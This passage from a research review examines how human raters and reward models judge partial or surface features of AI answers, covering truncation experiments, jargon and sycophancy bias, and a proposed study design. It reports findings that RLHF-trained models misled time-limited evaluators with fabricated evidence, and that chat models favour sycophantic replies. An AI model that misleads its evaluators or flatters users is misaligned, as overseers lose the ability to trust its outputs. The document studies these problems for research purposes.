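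But the relation appeared when the measure was other participants' perceptions of the models instead of text features. People who gave a quality higher priority favoured models that others perceived as strong in it, by 0.85 rating points (standard error 0.23). This fits the idea that people care about the qualities they name but recognise them by cues they don't mention. A more mundane explanation is that the text features measured those qualities poorly, and most of them did correspond only weakly to what participants perceived.

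Comments about concrete features were more informative. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones. The researchers' coding rules missed most indirect requests, so this result applies to people who asked fairly plainly. It suggests asking raters about specific features, such as length or tone, as well as the qualities they care about, when investigating an implicit theory.

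### Raters short of time

Hosking and colleagues asked their crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but it is doubtful how many did. Workers earned £0.60 for each pair of responses they checked for errors, and median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than 2.8 minutes. In that time, a worker had to read the prompt, which could include a news article, read both responses, and make fourteen judgements about errors.

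*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) limited the time evaluators had to judge a model's output in two tasks. In the first, 35 evaluators with experience in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. The model chose one of two possible answers and argued for it. In the second, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

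Evaluators judged model outputs from before and after reinforcement learning on 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which. The last two columns of the table cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong judgements before | Wrong judgements after | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
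|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage, general chat preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%. Even before the model underwent this training, evaluators did only slightly better than that on the passages, and afterwards, in one setting, they did worse. Haste alone would push the error rate towards 50%, not above it, so something in the arguments must have led many evaluators to the wrong answer, perhaps the fabricated evidence and greater consistency that Wen and colleagues describe.

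These tasks combine unseen and unchecked quality. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, so reading one of average length in three minutes would require more than 1,200 words a minute. Evaluators could read the model's whole argument but not all the text they needed to check it. Programs are similar in a less obvious way, because evaluators can see the code but not what it does with a particular input until someone runs it.

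In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they had to infer most of a program's behaviour. Wen and colleagues give an example of a program that passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the original dataset. The evaluator reasonably but wrongly assumed that the rest of the program's behaviour was like the sample they had seen.

The study can't show how many of these errors the time limit caused, because every evaluator on a task had the same limit. The correct answers for the passages came from people who had no limit, so the questions were answerable with enough time. But those people answered without seeing a model's argument, which could have swayed them. To isolate the effect of time, researchers would have to give the same outputs to similar evaluators with different limits.

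Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the study's claims about training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They reviewed the code and reported major bugs that they believe made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. Wen and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. The criticism matters less for the findings about raters, because the error rates before training don't depend on the disputed training, and the later outputs fooled time-limited evaluators more often regardless of how the models came to write them.

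### Judging a clip by where it leads

Showing raters clips of behaviour is closer to showing them part of an output, because the behaviour continues after the clip ends. A rater might judge only what happens in the clip, or also consider what it leads to.

The usual method, which Christiano and colleagues used for their video clips, assumes that raters consider only what happens in the clip. It uses the *partial return* $R(c)$ of a clip $c$, the sum of the rewards within it, as the clip's score in the Bradley–Terry formula.

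Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge a clip by its *regret*, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest total reward that anyone could still obtain from situation $s$. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_T$ is

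$$\text{regret}(c) = V^*(s_0) - \big[R(c) + V^*(s_T)\big]$$

and people tend to prefer the clip with less of it. The Bradley–Terry formula applies again, with regret counted as a negative score.

Suppose a van has to reach a destination and loses 1 point for each step it takes. Two clips each begin with the van five steps away and last two steps. In one clip the van drives towards the destination, and in the other it drives away.

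| Clip | Partial return | Best total from the start | Best total from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the destination | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Away from the destination | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

Both clips have the same partial return, so the usual model predicts that half of raters will prefer each. The regret model predicts that 98% will prefer the clip in which the van drives towards the destination.

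To see which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a similar delivery task. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, while road surfaces, coins and roadblocks had smaller effects. After playing the game, participants compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers removed people who misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

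The regret model predicted these preferences modestly better than the partial-return model, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62, where guessing would give 0.69. The regret model gave the actual choices a probability of about 57% on (geometric) average, and the partial-return model gave them 54%. A more direct test compared only pairs with the same difference in partial return. Within these groups, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects, with rank correlations of at least 0.3, so they were judging clips partly by what was likely to happen after them.

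Participants knew the rules and could see the map, so they could work out what a clip implied without guessing at hidden information. The regret model is also based on the best possible continuation, not the most likely one. Someone who sees the van drive away from its destination may conclude that the driver is incompetent and will keep making mistakes. That inference is closer to an implicit theory, but it would often lead to the same choice of clip as the regret model, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

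If people judge clips by regret and developers treat the labels as judgements of partial return, the learned scores will mix what happened in a clip with what it made possible. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of this mistake. In the delivery task, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model with about 18 to 90 preferences, but both always did with about 180 or more. However, Knox and colleagues had chosen part of the data specifically to help the partial-return model, and without that part the model did worse than driving at random.

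Knox and colleagues show that the two preference models give identical predictions for complete answers to the same prompt, because nothing follows the end of an answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) likewise reports that the main method of fine-tuning language models on preferences can be derived from either model.

The models differ when a rater sees only the first two paragraphs. A rater who follows partial return judges those paragraphs alone. One who follows regret also considers the best ending still possible, but this would rarely change the choice, because a hesitant opening and a confident one can both lead to an excellent ending. A rater with an implicit theory expects the ending that this kind of writer would usually produce, and may strongly favour the confident opening. Showing some raters whole answers and others only the openings would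 help to distinguish these three kinds of rater, but none of Knox et al., Hosking et al. and Wen et al. did this.

### Labels without a settled preference

A rater who can't tell which answer is better still has to choose, so the label may not reflect any preference. Survey researchers call an answer that someone gives without holding an opinion a non-attitude. They distinguish it from a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that both are common in human feedback. Their position paper also includes new analyses of two existing datasets.

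Researchers looked for cases in which the same person had rated very similar items. In PRISM, the ratings in 136 of 683 such pairs differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the ratings in 240 of 673 pairs differed by that much. One person rated one prompt about sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and another 0, although the researchers considered the two prompts equivalent.

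The PRISM pairs included 44 inconsistent ratings of the same response to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 (32%) as constructed preferences. One person rated a model's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The 57% is a share of inconsistent ratings only, so it doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are overall. The classification also depends partly on content, since the researchers treated an inconsistency as a non-attitude if the response gave people no plausible basis for a preference. Their finding that all inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes therefore follows largely from the definition.

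If raters who see only part of an output have no opinion and choose at random, their labels only add noise. If they instead construct a preference from whatever is most noticeable, they will probably rely mostly on the visible opening, and raters who notice the same things will err in the same direction. Kishor's students, who rated a professor on qualities that his description left out, could have been doing either.

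Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent annotators skewed the overall ratings in PluriHarms. The less consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the other half, and leaving out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers interpret this as a systematic bias towards leniency, but random answers could produce the same pattern. Random answers average 50 on a 100-point scale, so if most of the prompts deserve high ratings, careless annotators will look lenient. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

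Repeating questions can reveal raters who have no stable view, but it would not reveal an implicit theory that raters share. A rater who always trusts confident openings, for example, will give the same answer every time.

Chen and colleagues compared how much weight different raters give to length, which had the strongest association with ratings of all the features they measured. On a scale adjusted for how widely each person's ratings vary, the average weight was 0.23, and stable differences between people had a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about nine in ten participants favour longer responses, which isn't necessarily a mistake. With a median of six conversations per person, the researchers couldn't reliably identify the participants who don't favour longer responses.

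## What reward models learn from early text and from surface cues

Raters' bias toward long or confident answers affects the policy only if the reward model learns it from their labels. Researchers have looked for such biases in reward models by truncating the training responses and by rewriting finished responses to change a single surface feature.

### Reward models trained on openings

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, asked how much of each response a reward model needs. They cut the responses in public preference datasets to the first 50, 40, 33 or 25% of their tokens (words or pieces of words) and left the labels unchanged. They then trained reward models on the shortened responses, starting each time from Gemma-2B-it, a small Google language model.

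They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scored the better response higher. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
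| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| SHP | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |

Half of each response was about as useful as the whole, and the RLHFlow model gained six points when using half. Using a quarter was clearly worse in every dataset, though the loss for SHP was only three points.

The steady Skywork total hides large changes in opposite directions.

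| RewardBench category, Skywork data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80.7 | 73.2 | 70.4 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| Chat, hard pairs | 70.4 | 71.1 | 69.7 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Safety | 82.2 | 80.7 | 79.5 | 81.6 | 80.3 |
| Reasoning | 70.4 | 77.7 | 81.0 | 70.6 | 74.5 |

At 40%, the model scored ten points lower on chat and almost eleven points higher on reasoning, so it had learned something different from the shorter text. The RLHFlow gain also comes from reasoning. Removing the second half of each response raised the reasoning score from 59.8 to 83.7 and changed the other three categories by less than three points.

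Whether the Skywork total rises at 40% depends on how the category scores are weighted. Their plain average falls from 75.9 to 75.2. No fixed weighting can produce all the published totals. Halving the UltraFeedback responses raised the two chat scores and the safety score by at least 1.5 points each and lowered the reasoning score by 1.5, yet the total fell by 0.6. That would require a weight of at least 71% on reasoning. With such weights, halving the Skywork responses would have raised the total by about three points, but the published rise is 0.03. The category scores are therefore a safer guide than the totals, although they too have no error bars.

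These reward models were also fairly weak. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 93.1 for a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same version of the Skywork data. Removing the later text makes little difference to a reward model that learns little from it, so the cut might reduce a stronger model's performance more.

In another test, Qi and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of four qualities rated in UltraFeedback, then measured how well each model predicted the dataset's labels. Average accuracy was 88% with full responses, 87% with the first 40%, 80% with the first 20% and 71% with the first 10%. For truthfulness, accuracy was 85% with full responses and 81% with the first 20%. Perhaps false statements tend to appear early in these responses, or the truthfulness ratings may follow a general impression that the opening already conveys,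 as in a halo effect.

### The labels came before the cut

These findings don't show what happens when raters see only the opening of a response. Qi and colleagues shortened responses that had already been labelled, so the labellers could use later text that the reward model never received. When raters see only the opening, the reward model instead receives later text that the raters did not see.

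The difference matters even if both reward models prefer confident openings. Suppose, as before, that a sound hidden part is worth 2 points, and that 70% of confident answers and 60% of hesitant ones are sound. Raters who read both answers in full pick the confident one 88% of the time if only it is sound, 12% of the time if only the hesitant one is sound, and half the time if both or neither are sound. Overall, they pick the confident answer in 53.8% of pairs. A reward model that receives only the openings learns to score confident ones about 0.15 points higher.

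Raters who see only the openings and believe the figures are 90% and 40% would teach the reward model a gap of 1 point. The reward model has then learned the raters' mistake, whereas in the first case it has learned roughly how much evidence a confident opening provides. RewardBench accuracy doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it depends only on which response scores higher.

### Who made the labels

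AI models labelled most of the Skywork data, although Qi and colleagues describe the labels as human annotations, and so does *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, whose reward models were trained on the same data. Liu and colleagues list the source of every part of the original 81,973 pairs. A reward model called ArmoRM labelled 73% of them by scoring five responses to each prompt, and the dataset paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. GPT-4 labelled another 10%.

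Liu and colleagues list people as the source of the remaining 17%, but nearly half of these pairs come from a safety dataset that used a rule instead of human comparisons to label the preferred response. The rule favored refusals for harmful prompts and answers for harmless ones. That leaves 7,221 pairs, or 9% of the total, for which people had rated the helpfulness of the responses. The version that Qi and colleagues used omits about 5,000 of the ArmoRM pairs, which hardly changes the shares.

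UltraFeedback is widely known as a collection of AI feedback from GPT-4. The origin of the RLHFlow labels is less clear. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half of the annotations in a larger RLHFlow mixture of about 700,000 pairs, but Qi and colleagues used a set of only 80,000. SHP is the exception, since people wrote its responses and supplied its preferences. Qi and colleagues added it to check whether their result depended on text from language models.

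This largely rules out one explanation for Skywork. Annotators in PreferRead skipped more words towards the end of a response, but ArmoRM receives the complete text. It may still give openings too much weight, and may have learned to do so from people who skimmed, but these experiments don't trace that indirect influence.

### Why half a response may be enough

The simplest explanation is that openings really do predict quality. Qi and colleagues give the example of asking whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. One response begins with the right answer and the other with the wrong one, so the first sentence is enough to tell which is better. A labeller, human or artificial, who prefers the right answer is not making a mistake, and neither is a reward model that identifies it from the first sentence.

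Some surface cues also remain after truncation. Because the researchers kept a fixed percentage of each response, a response twice as long as the other stayed twice as long. If the labels correlate with length, a reward model can learn this from a quarter of the text as easily as from all of it, without learning anything about openings. The same is true of numbered lists and headings that start early.

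Labellers may instead have judged mainly by the opening. SHP is the best dataset for checking this, since its labels come from people. The total score with SHP data barely changes when responses are cut to their first 40%. That fits the idea, but it would also fit labellers who read everything and found that good openings had good endings. On the hard chat pairs, however, accuracy with SHP data fell from 60.4% with full responses to 51.6%, close to guessing, with the first third. This is evidence against the idea, because the reward model had learned something from the later text that it did not learn from the opening.

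RewardBench itself may favor reward models that rely on early cues. A refusal is usually clear from the first sentence, so a reward model needs few words to distinguish it from an answer. This would explain why the safety score with Skywork data stayed between 79.5 and 82.2 whatever the researchers cut. A benchmark of answers that start well but end with errors, such as the tenancy answer with the repealed statute, would be a harder test.

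The main experiments also lack an obvious comparison, training on the second halves. The first half can be enough even when the second half also contains information, since either half will do if a response is clear and accurate throughout. To show that the signal is concentrated at the start, the researchers would need to find that reward models learn less from the second halves.

They also compared a policy trained with direct preference optimisation with the model it started from, and found that the two differed most in their predictions for the first tokens of a response. But both models were continuing the same text at each point, and once a refusal has begun, there is little choice about what comes next. Training could therefore leave their predictions similar at the end of a response even if the labels depended on every paragraph.

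The policy results are also less reassuring than the word "minimal" suggests. Before this training, the policy won 21.5% of comparisons against a standard opponent, with GPT-4o as judge and an adjustment for length. Training on full responses raised this to 24.9%, and training on the first half raised it to 25.2%. Training on the first quarter gave no benefit, with a win rate of 21.1%. Qi and colleagues warn that truncated data may improve metrics while moving a model further from what people value.

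### Scores for unfinished responses

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes many responses to one prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Finishing the responses that won't be picked wastes computation, so several teams have tried scoring incomplete responses and stopping the weak ones early.

*Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) describes two responses to a request for help with stealing from a bank account. One starts by saying never to do this, and the other starts to explain how hackers proceed. The refusal scored 2.92 after 256 tokens and 8.19 at the end, while the explanation scored −1.88 and then −0.50. Among 1,000 responses to this prompt, stopping every response that scored below the eventual winner at 256 tokens would have saved about 85% of the tokens. Because the eventual winner's early score isn't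 known in advance, the paper's method repeatedly drops a fixed share of the lowest-scoring responses instead.

*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) makes a stronger claim for mathematics. It used a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution, and reports that scores after only 32 to 64 tokens reliably predict final scores. Few solutions can contain an answer by then, so these early scores depend on how the solution starts.

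*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports that, on 50 general conversation prompts, the correlation between partial and final scores was 0.51 after the first block of tokens and 0.97 after the third. Kendall's $\tau$, which compares rankings, rose from 0.42 to 0.84. Without ties, the share of pairs that both sets of scores rank in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$, so the first-block scores agreed with the final scores on 71% of pairs and the third-block scores on 92%.

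These correlations overstate how well an opening predicts the rest, because the final score also covers the opening. Suppose a response has $n$ blocks, each block adds an independent amount to the score, and all the amounts vary equally. The correlation between the score after $k$ blocks and the final score is then

$$\sqrt{k/n}$$

With four blocks, the correlation is 0.50 after the first and 0.87 after the third, even though we assume that no block helps predict the next. The observed 0.51 could therefore arise without any prediction of later text. The observed 0.97 is higher than in this simple case, but some responses may have been nearly complete by the third block.

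Other researchers have found the early scores unreliable. *TreeBoN* (2024) tracked the scores of two responses sentence by sentence and found large swings, with one sentence raising the score by 3.70 points and another lowering it by 2.66. A response with a low early score could still end with a very high one. Two examples can't show how often this happens, but Sun and colleagues mention the same risk. Both papers give the same explanation, that reward models normally learn from complete responses and so aren't trained to score partial ones.

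Some teams have therefore changed the training. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) trains a reward model so that its scores for partial and complete responses agree. It uses another reward model, trained on full responses, to decide which partial pairs are trustworthy enough to keep. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the score of an unfinished response should equal the average final score of its possible completions. For a prompt $x$ and the first $t$ tokens of a response $y$, the target is

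$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) \mid x, y_{\le t}\big]$$

This is what an ideally informed rater would expect after reading the same opening. It also suggests a better test than correlation with the final score, which is to check whether the later change in the score, $r - V$, is uncorrelated with $V$. If a reward model overrates confident openings, the scores of confident answers will tend to fall as more text arrives, so $r - V$ will be negatively correlated with $V$. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* includes this test.

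Its examples also show a reward model's score changing as text is added. For a question about the capital of Italy, the response "Rome" scored highest. Adding that Rome is known as the Eternal City lowered the score, which partly recovered once the correct statement was complete. Changing the answer to "Rome, GA", a city in the US state of Georgia, also lowered the score. These are very short responses to an easy question, so they show only that a good opening does not determine the final score.

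Even a perfect forecast would only match the reward model's own final score. If the reward model overrates confident answers throughout, its early scores can predict its final ones very well even when both are too high for an answer that gets the law wrong.

### One surface feature at a time

Correlations within natural responses can't isolate the effect of a cue, since confident answers may also be longer and better organised. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* therefore used a language model to rewrite a response to strengthen one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user (sycophancy) or vagueness. The model then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

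The researchers collected three human judgements for each of 100 pairs per feature and tested four reward models trained on Skywork data. They measured skew, which is how often a reward model preferred the version with more of the feature, and what they call miscalibration, which is how often its choice differed from the human majority's.

The reward models disagreed with the majority of people most often for vagueness and jargon, on more than 50% of pairs. For list structure, they disagreed on only about 15%, because people preferred lists about as strongly as the models did. The models' preference for agreement with the user was, if anything, slightly weaker than people's, but they still disagreed with the majority on roughly 40% of pairs. A reward model can thus have the same average preference as its raters but favor different responses.

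These figures are somewhat rough. With 100 pairs, a rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ten points. Participants could call a tie, but the formula treats every pair without a majority for the rewritten feature as if people preferred the plainer version. A pair that most people called a tie therefore counts as a disagreement whenever the reward model chose the version with the feature.

The results are surprising because part of the Skywork data should work against such cues. About a tenth of its pairs come from OffsetBias, a dataset in which the rejected responses look well-formed but contain specific errors. That share was apparently too small to keep the reward models from giving higher scores to jargon and vagueness.

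### Does training amplify the raters' bias?

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports that the five features predict the reward models' choices nearly three times as strongly as people's, with average correlations of +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people. This ratio ignores the signs. On average, the reward models favored the features and people slightly disfavored them, so the models' preference is closer to a reversal of people's than an exaggeration of it.

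The researchers argue that reward models may amplify small imbalances in their training data into strong preferences. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response was structured, it was the preferred one 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one used jargon.

Reward models may amplify raters' biases, but the skew can't show whether they do, because it counts only which response scores higher, not by how much. Suppose a reward model learns exactly the preference for jargon in its training labels, which favor jargon 54.4% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that share corresponds to a score gap of about 0.18 points. If two responses differ only in jargon, the one with jargon always scores 0.18 points higher, so the skew is 100%. A majority of three raters with the same preference, making independent random errors, would choose jargon only 57% of the time. The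 reward model would look far more biased than the raters, even though it had learned their preference exactly. To measure amplification, researchers should convert the score gaps into probabilities and compare those with the share of individual raters who chose each response.

A gap of 0.18 points rarely matters when one response is much better than the other. But best-of-N sampling picks the highest-scoring of many responses, and when these are otherwise nearly equal, even a small gap can decide which one is chosen. A reward model can therefore increase the jargon in a policy's responses even if it rewards jargon no more than its raters did.

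Counting choices can make a weak human preference for jargon look uniform in the reward model's choices, but it can't turn a human preference for plain text into a preference for jargon. Something else must explain why the reward models' preference has the opposite sign from that of the people who judged the rewritten pairs.

One possible explanation is that those people did not make the training labels. The researchers recruited them separately to rate the rewritten pairs, while ArmoRM labelled most of the Skywork data. If the 2,500 pairs are a random sample, the 54.4% mostly reflects ArmoRM's preference for jargon. The raters also saw pairs in which one feature stood out, which the researchers suggest made it more noticeable than in ordinary responses. The experiment is good evidence that commonly used reward models can favor surface features that people do not. It is much weaker evidence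 that training enlarged a human bias, because most of the labels did not come from people.

### An attempted repair

The researchers then tried to correct the reward models with additional data. They took training pairs in which neither response had the feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. They used the new pairs to train the reward models to prefer the original chosen response over the altered rejected one. To keep the training data varied, the researchers also added ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chat models.

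After this training, average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores stayed about the same. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

Both failures follow from the method, because every added pair trains the reward model to score the feature lower, whether or not the score was too high. The reward models already scored lists about as highly as people did, so the extra data made them score lists too low. The same would happen with confident openings, which deserve a little credit in the tenancy example and would lose all of it. Repairing a reward model this way therefore requires knowing how much credit the suspected feature deserves.

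The responses in the added pairs also differ in more than jargon. The chosen response was already better before GPT-4o added jargon to the rejected one, so the reward model could often predict the new label without relying on jargon. Pairs that differ only in jargon would train the model more directly on that feature, but deciding which version is better would again require human judgement or a check against the facts.

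### Associations the model had before it saw a label

A reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on a large amount of human writing. Liu and colleagues, for instance, took existing chat models, replaced the final layer with one that outputs a score, and trained the result on preference pairs. If people commonly write as though confidence and knowledge go together, the language model may have learned this association before any rater compared two answers.

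Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, looked for associations of this kind in one model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. To measure the human associations, they used about 77 million ratings of fictional characters by visitors to a website, on scales such as cowardly to brave. They calculated how strongly each pair of traits went together across 2,000 characters. The results describe a shared implicit theory about people and, as the researchers point out, reflect impressions, not what the characters are really like.

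They asked the model to respond to everyday situations as a character at one end of each scale, then as a character at the other end. They recorded the model's internal activity while it wrote and subtracted the average for one end from the average for the other. This gave a direction in the model's internal space for each of 385 traits, so they could calculate how similar any two directions were.

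The two sets of relations matched closely, with a correlation of 0.77. Near-synonyms alone would produce some agreement, the objection Cadwell and Jenkins had raised to the questionnaires on teaching. Geng and colleagues therefore removed comparisons between traits that people treat as almost interchangeable, and the correlation was still 0.71. The character names in the prompts also raised the correlation, but on traits they could test both ways, it was still 0.64 without names, compared with 0.78 with them.

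The strongest pattern in the model's directions grouped "knowledgeable" with "precise" and "ignorant" with "vague". A rater of the tenancy answers might use the same association to infer from a crisp opening that the legal advice is sound. The association can also mislead the model. Geng and colleagues used the directions to infer characters' traits from quoted lines. Based on his confident speech, the fictional lawyer Denny Crane came out as focused and precise, but people had rated him as absent-minded and in decline.

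A reward model built on such a language model could favour confidence even if its raters did not. The earlier ridge example needed visible and hidden features to be correlated in the training responses. Here they need not be. Suppose soundness $s$ and confidence $c$ are independent in the training data, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the labels reward soundness alone. The language model, however, represents what the two have in common strongly and the difference between them weakly:

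$$a = 2\cdot\frac{s+c}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad b = \frac12\cdot\frac{s-c}{\sqrt 2}$$

If training fits $s$ from $a$ and $b$ with a penalty of 0.25 on the squared weights, it recovers 94% of the common part but only 50% of the difference. The resulting score is

$$0.72\,s + 0.22\,c$$

Confidence gets almost a third as much weight as soundness, although no rater rewarded it and it did not accompany soundness in the data. As in the earlier example, more comparisons would weaken the effect, but a small dataset may only partly correct the association.

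We don't know whether real reward models behave like this. Geng and colleagues studied character traits rather than qualities of answers, and they did not test whether the model uses these relations when it judges anything. The developers of Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct had also trained it to follow instructions after pretraining, so some of its associations may come from that later training. The researchers think the structure is latent in language and expect other models to share it, but they examined only this one.

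*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also tested three commercial chat models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, by asking them to choose between the rewritten responses. These models also favoured vague responses more than people did, and they preferred the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. They did not have the Skywork training that the four reward models shared, so some of these preferences can arise without it. However, their developers had probably trained them on other preference data, so this comparison doesn't separate the effects of early text from those of later feedback either.

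A similarity between a reward model and its raters is poor evidence that the model learned it from them. If both favor answers that open confidently, the model may have learned this preference from the raters' labels, or both may have learned it from the same kind of writing. The labels explain the preference only to the extent that it changes when they change, which researchers can test by training two copies of the same language model on labels from raters with different beliefs.

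## How to measure the distortion and its inheritance in one study

Researchers can control how much of an answer raters see more easily than they can control what raters believe. One group of raters could see only the openings of a set of answers while another reads the same answers in full. Researchers would then train one copy of a language model on each group's labels. If the copies consistently differ in how they score confident openings, the difference must come from the labels, because everything else was the same.

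One study could test, on the same material, whether raters infer what they did not see, whether their inferences err in a shared direction, and whether the reward model learns the error. This study is only a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative unless they come from a named source, but researchers have already used most of its parts separately. In one experiment, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* taught some people to judge clips by partial return and others by regret, then learned reward functions from each group's preferences. Reward functions learned from people taught to judge by regret led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from untaught people. *TIGER* (2026) trained separate reward models on different raters' scores for research ideas. When two language models served as raters, the reward model trained on one rater's scores predicted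 that rater's preferences 9 percentage points better than the reward model trained on the other's (95 percent interval 5.6 to 12.5). Reward models can therefore learn differences between sources of labels.

### Giving raters different views

Each rater should keep the same view throughout. Switching raters between views would cancel out their personal tendencies, but a rater who reads thirty complete answers learns how often confident openings lead to sound endings, which could correct the very belief the study is meant to measure.

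Partial-view raters need to know that their choice applies to the whole answer, and roughly how much text is hidden. Some may still judge only the visible text. To check, researchers can show a third group the same openings and ask which opening is better. If this group and the partial-view raters choose alike, there is no sign that the partial-view raters infer anything about the hidden text.

Researchers should also ask a random half of the partial-view raters how likely each hidden part is to be sound. The question may prompt an inference that raters would not otherwise make, so researchers should compare the two halves to see whether asking changed their choices.

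Raters also need a "cannot judge" option that is separate from "equally good" and "both bad". *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gave annotators a single option for "both bad" and "cannot judge", but here the two mean different things. Raters who choose "cannot judge" should then give their best guess, so that researchers can analyse the labels with and without these guesses.

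The order of the answers should be random because annotators may favour whichever response they read last. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, though better models may have written more of the second responses.

### Natural and constructed pairs

The study needs ordinary pairs of model answers to train the reward models and to measure how well openings predict endings. It also needs constructed pairs in which the endings vary while the openings stay the same. For the tenancy question, researchers could write a confident and a hesitant opening, and combine each with both a sound ending and one that relies on the repealed statute. Pairing a confident answer with a hesitant one then gives four versions: both endings are sound, both are flawed, only the confident answer's is sound,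 or only the hesitant answer's is. All four look identical in the partial view, so one set of partial-view labels covers them all.

The constructed pairs can't show whether raters' beliefs are accurate. If sound and flawed endings follow each opening equally often, the opening's confidence doesn't predict whether the ending is sound. Raters who trust confidence the right amount in ordinary answers would then look biased.

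If a language model writes the openings, it may change more than their tone. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed this with film reviews in *RATE*. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel and asked GPT-4o to change only the beginning. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, which raised one review's score from −7.6 to −5.6. When it rewrote the review to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites therefore correctly showed that the first letter had no effect.

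This method works if the model's unintended changes are the same in both directions. It fails if the model adds facts whenever it makes a text sound confident, so people should check the openings for added facts. The endings should be pasted in after the rewriting so that it can't affect them.

### Separating distortion from information loss

For each pair $j$, let $p_j$ be the share of partial-view raters who choose the confident answer, and $f_j$ the share of full-view raters who do. The view effect is the difference between them. Let $m_j$ be the best prediction of $f_j$ from the visible text alone. The view effect then has two parts:

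$$p_j - f_j = \underbrace{(p_j - m_j)}_{\text{distortion}} + \underbrace{(m_j - f_j)}_{\text{information loss}}$$

The table applies this to the earlier example. The hidden part is sound in 70% of confident answers and 60% of hesitant ones, but partial-view raters believe the figures are 90% and 40%. A sound hidden part is worth 2 points, and full-view raters recognise it. The last three columns are in percentage points.

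| Which hidden part is sound | Share of pairs | Full view | Partial view | View effect | Distortion | Information loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the confident answer's | 28% | 88% | 73% | −15 | 19 | −34 |
| Only the hesitant answer's | 18% | 12% | 73% | 61 | 19 | 42 |
| Both or neither | 54% | 50% | 73% | 23 | 19 | 4 |
| Average | | 54% | 73% | 19 | 19 | 0 |

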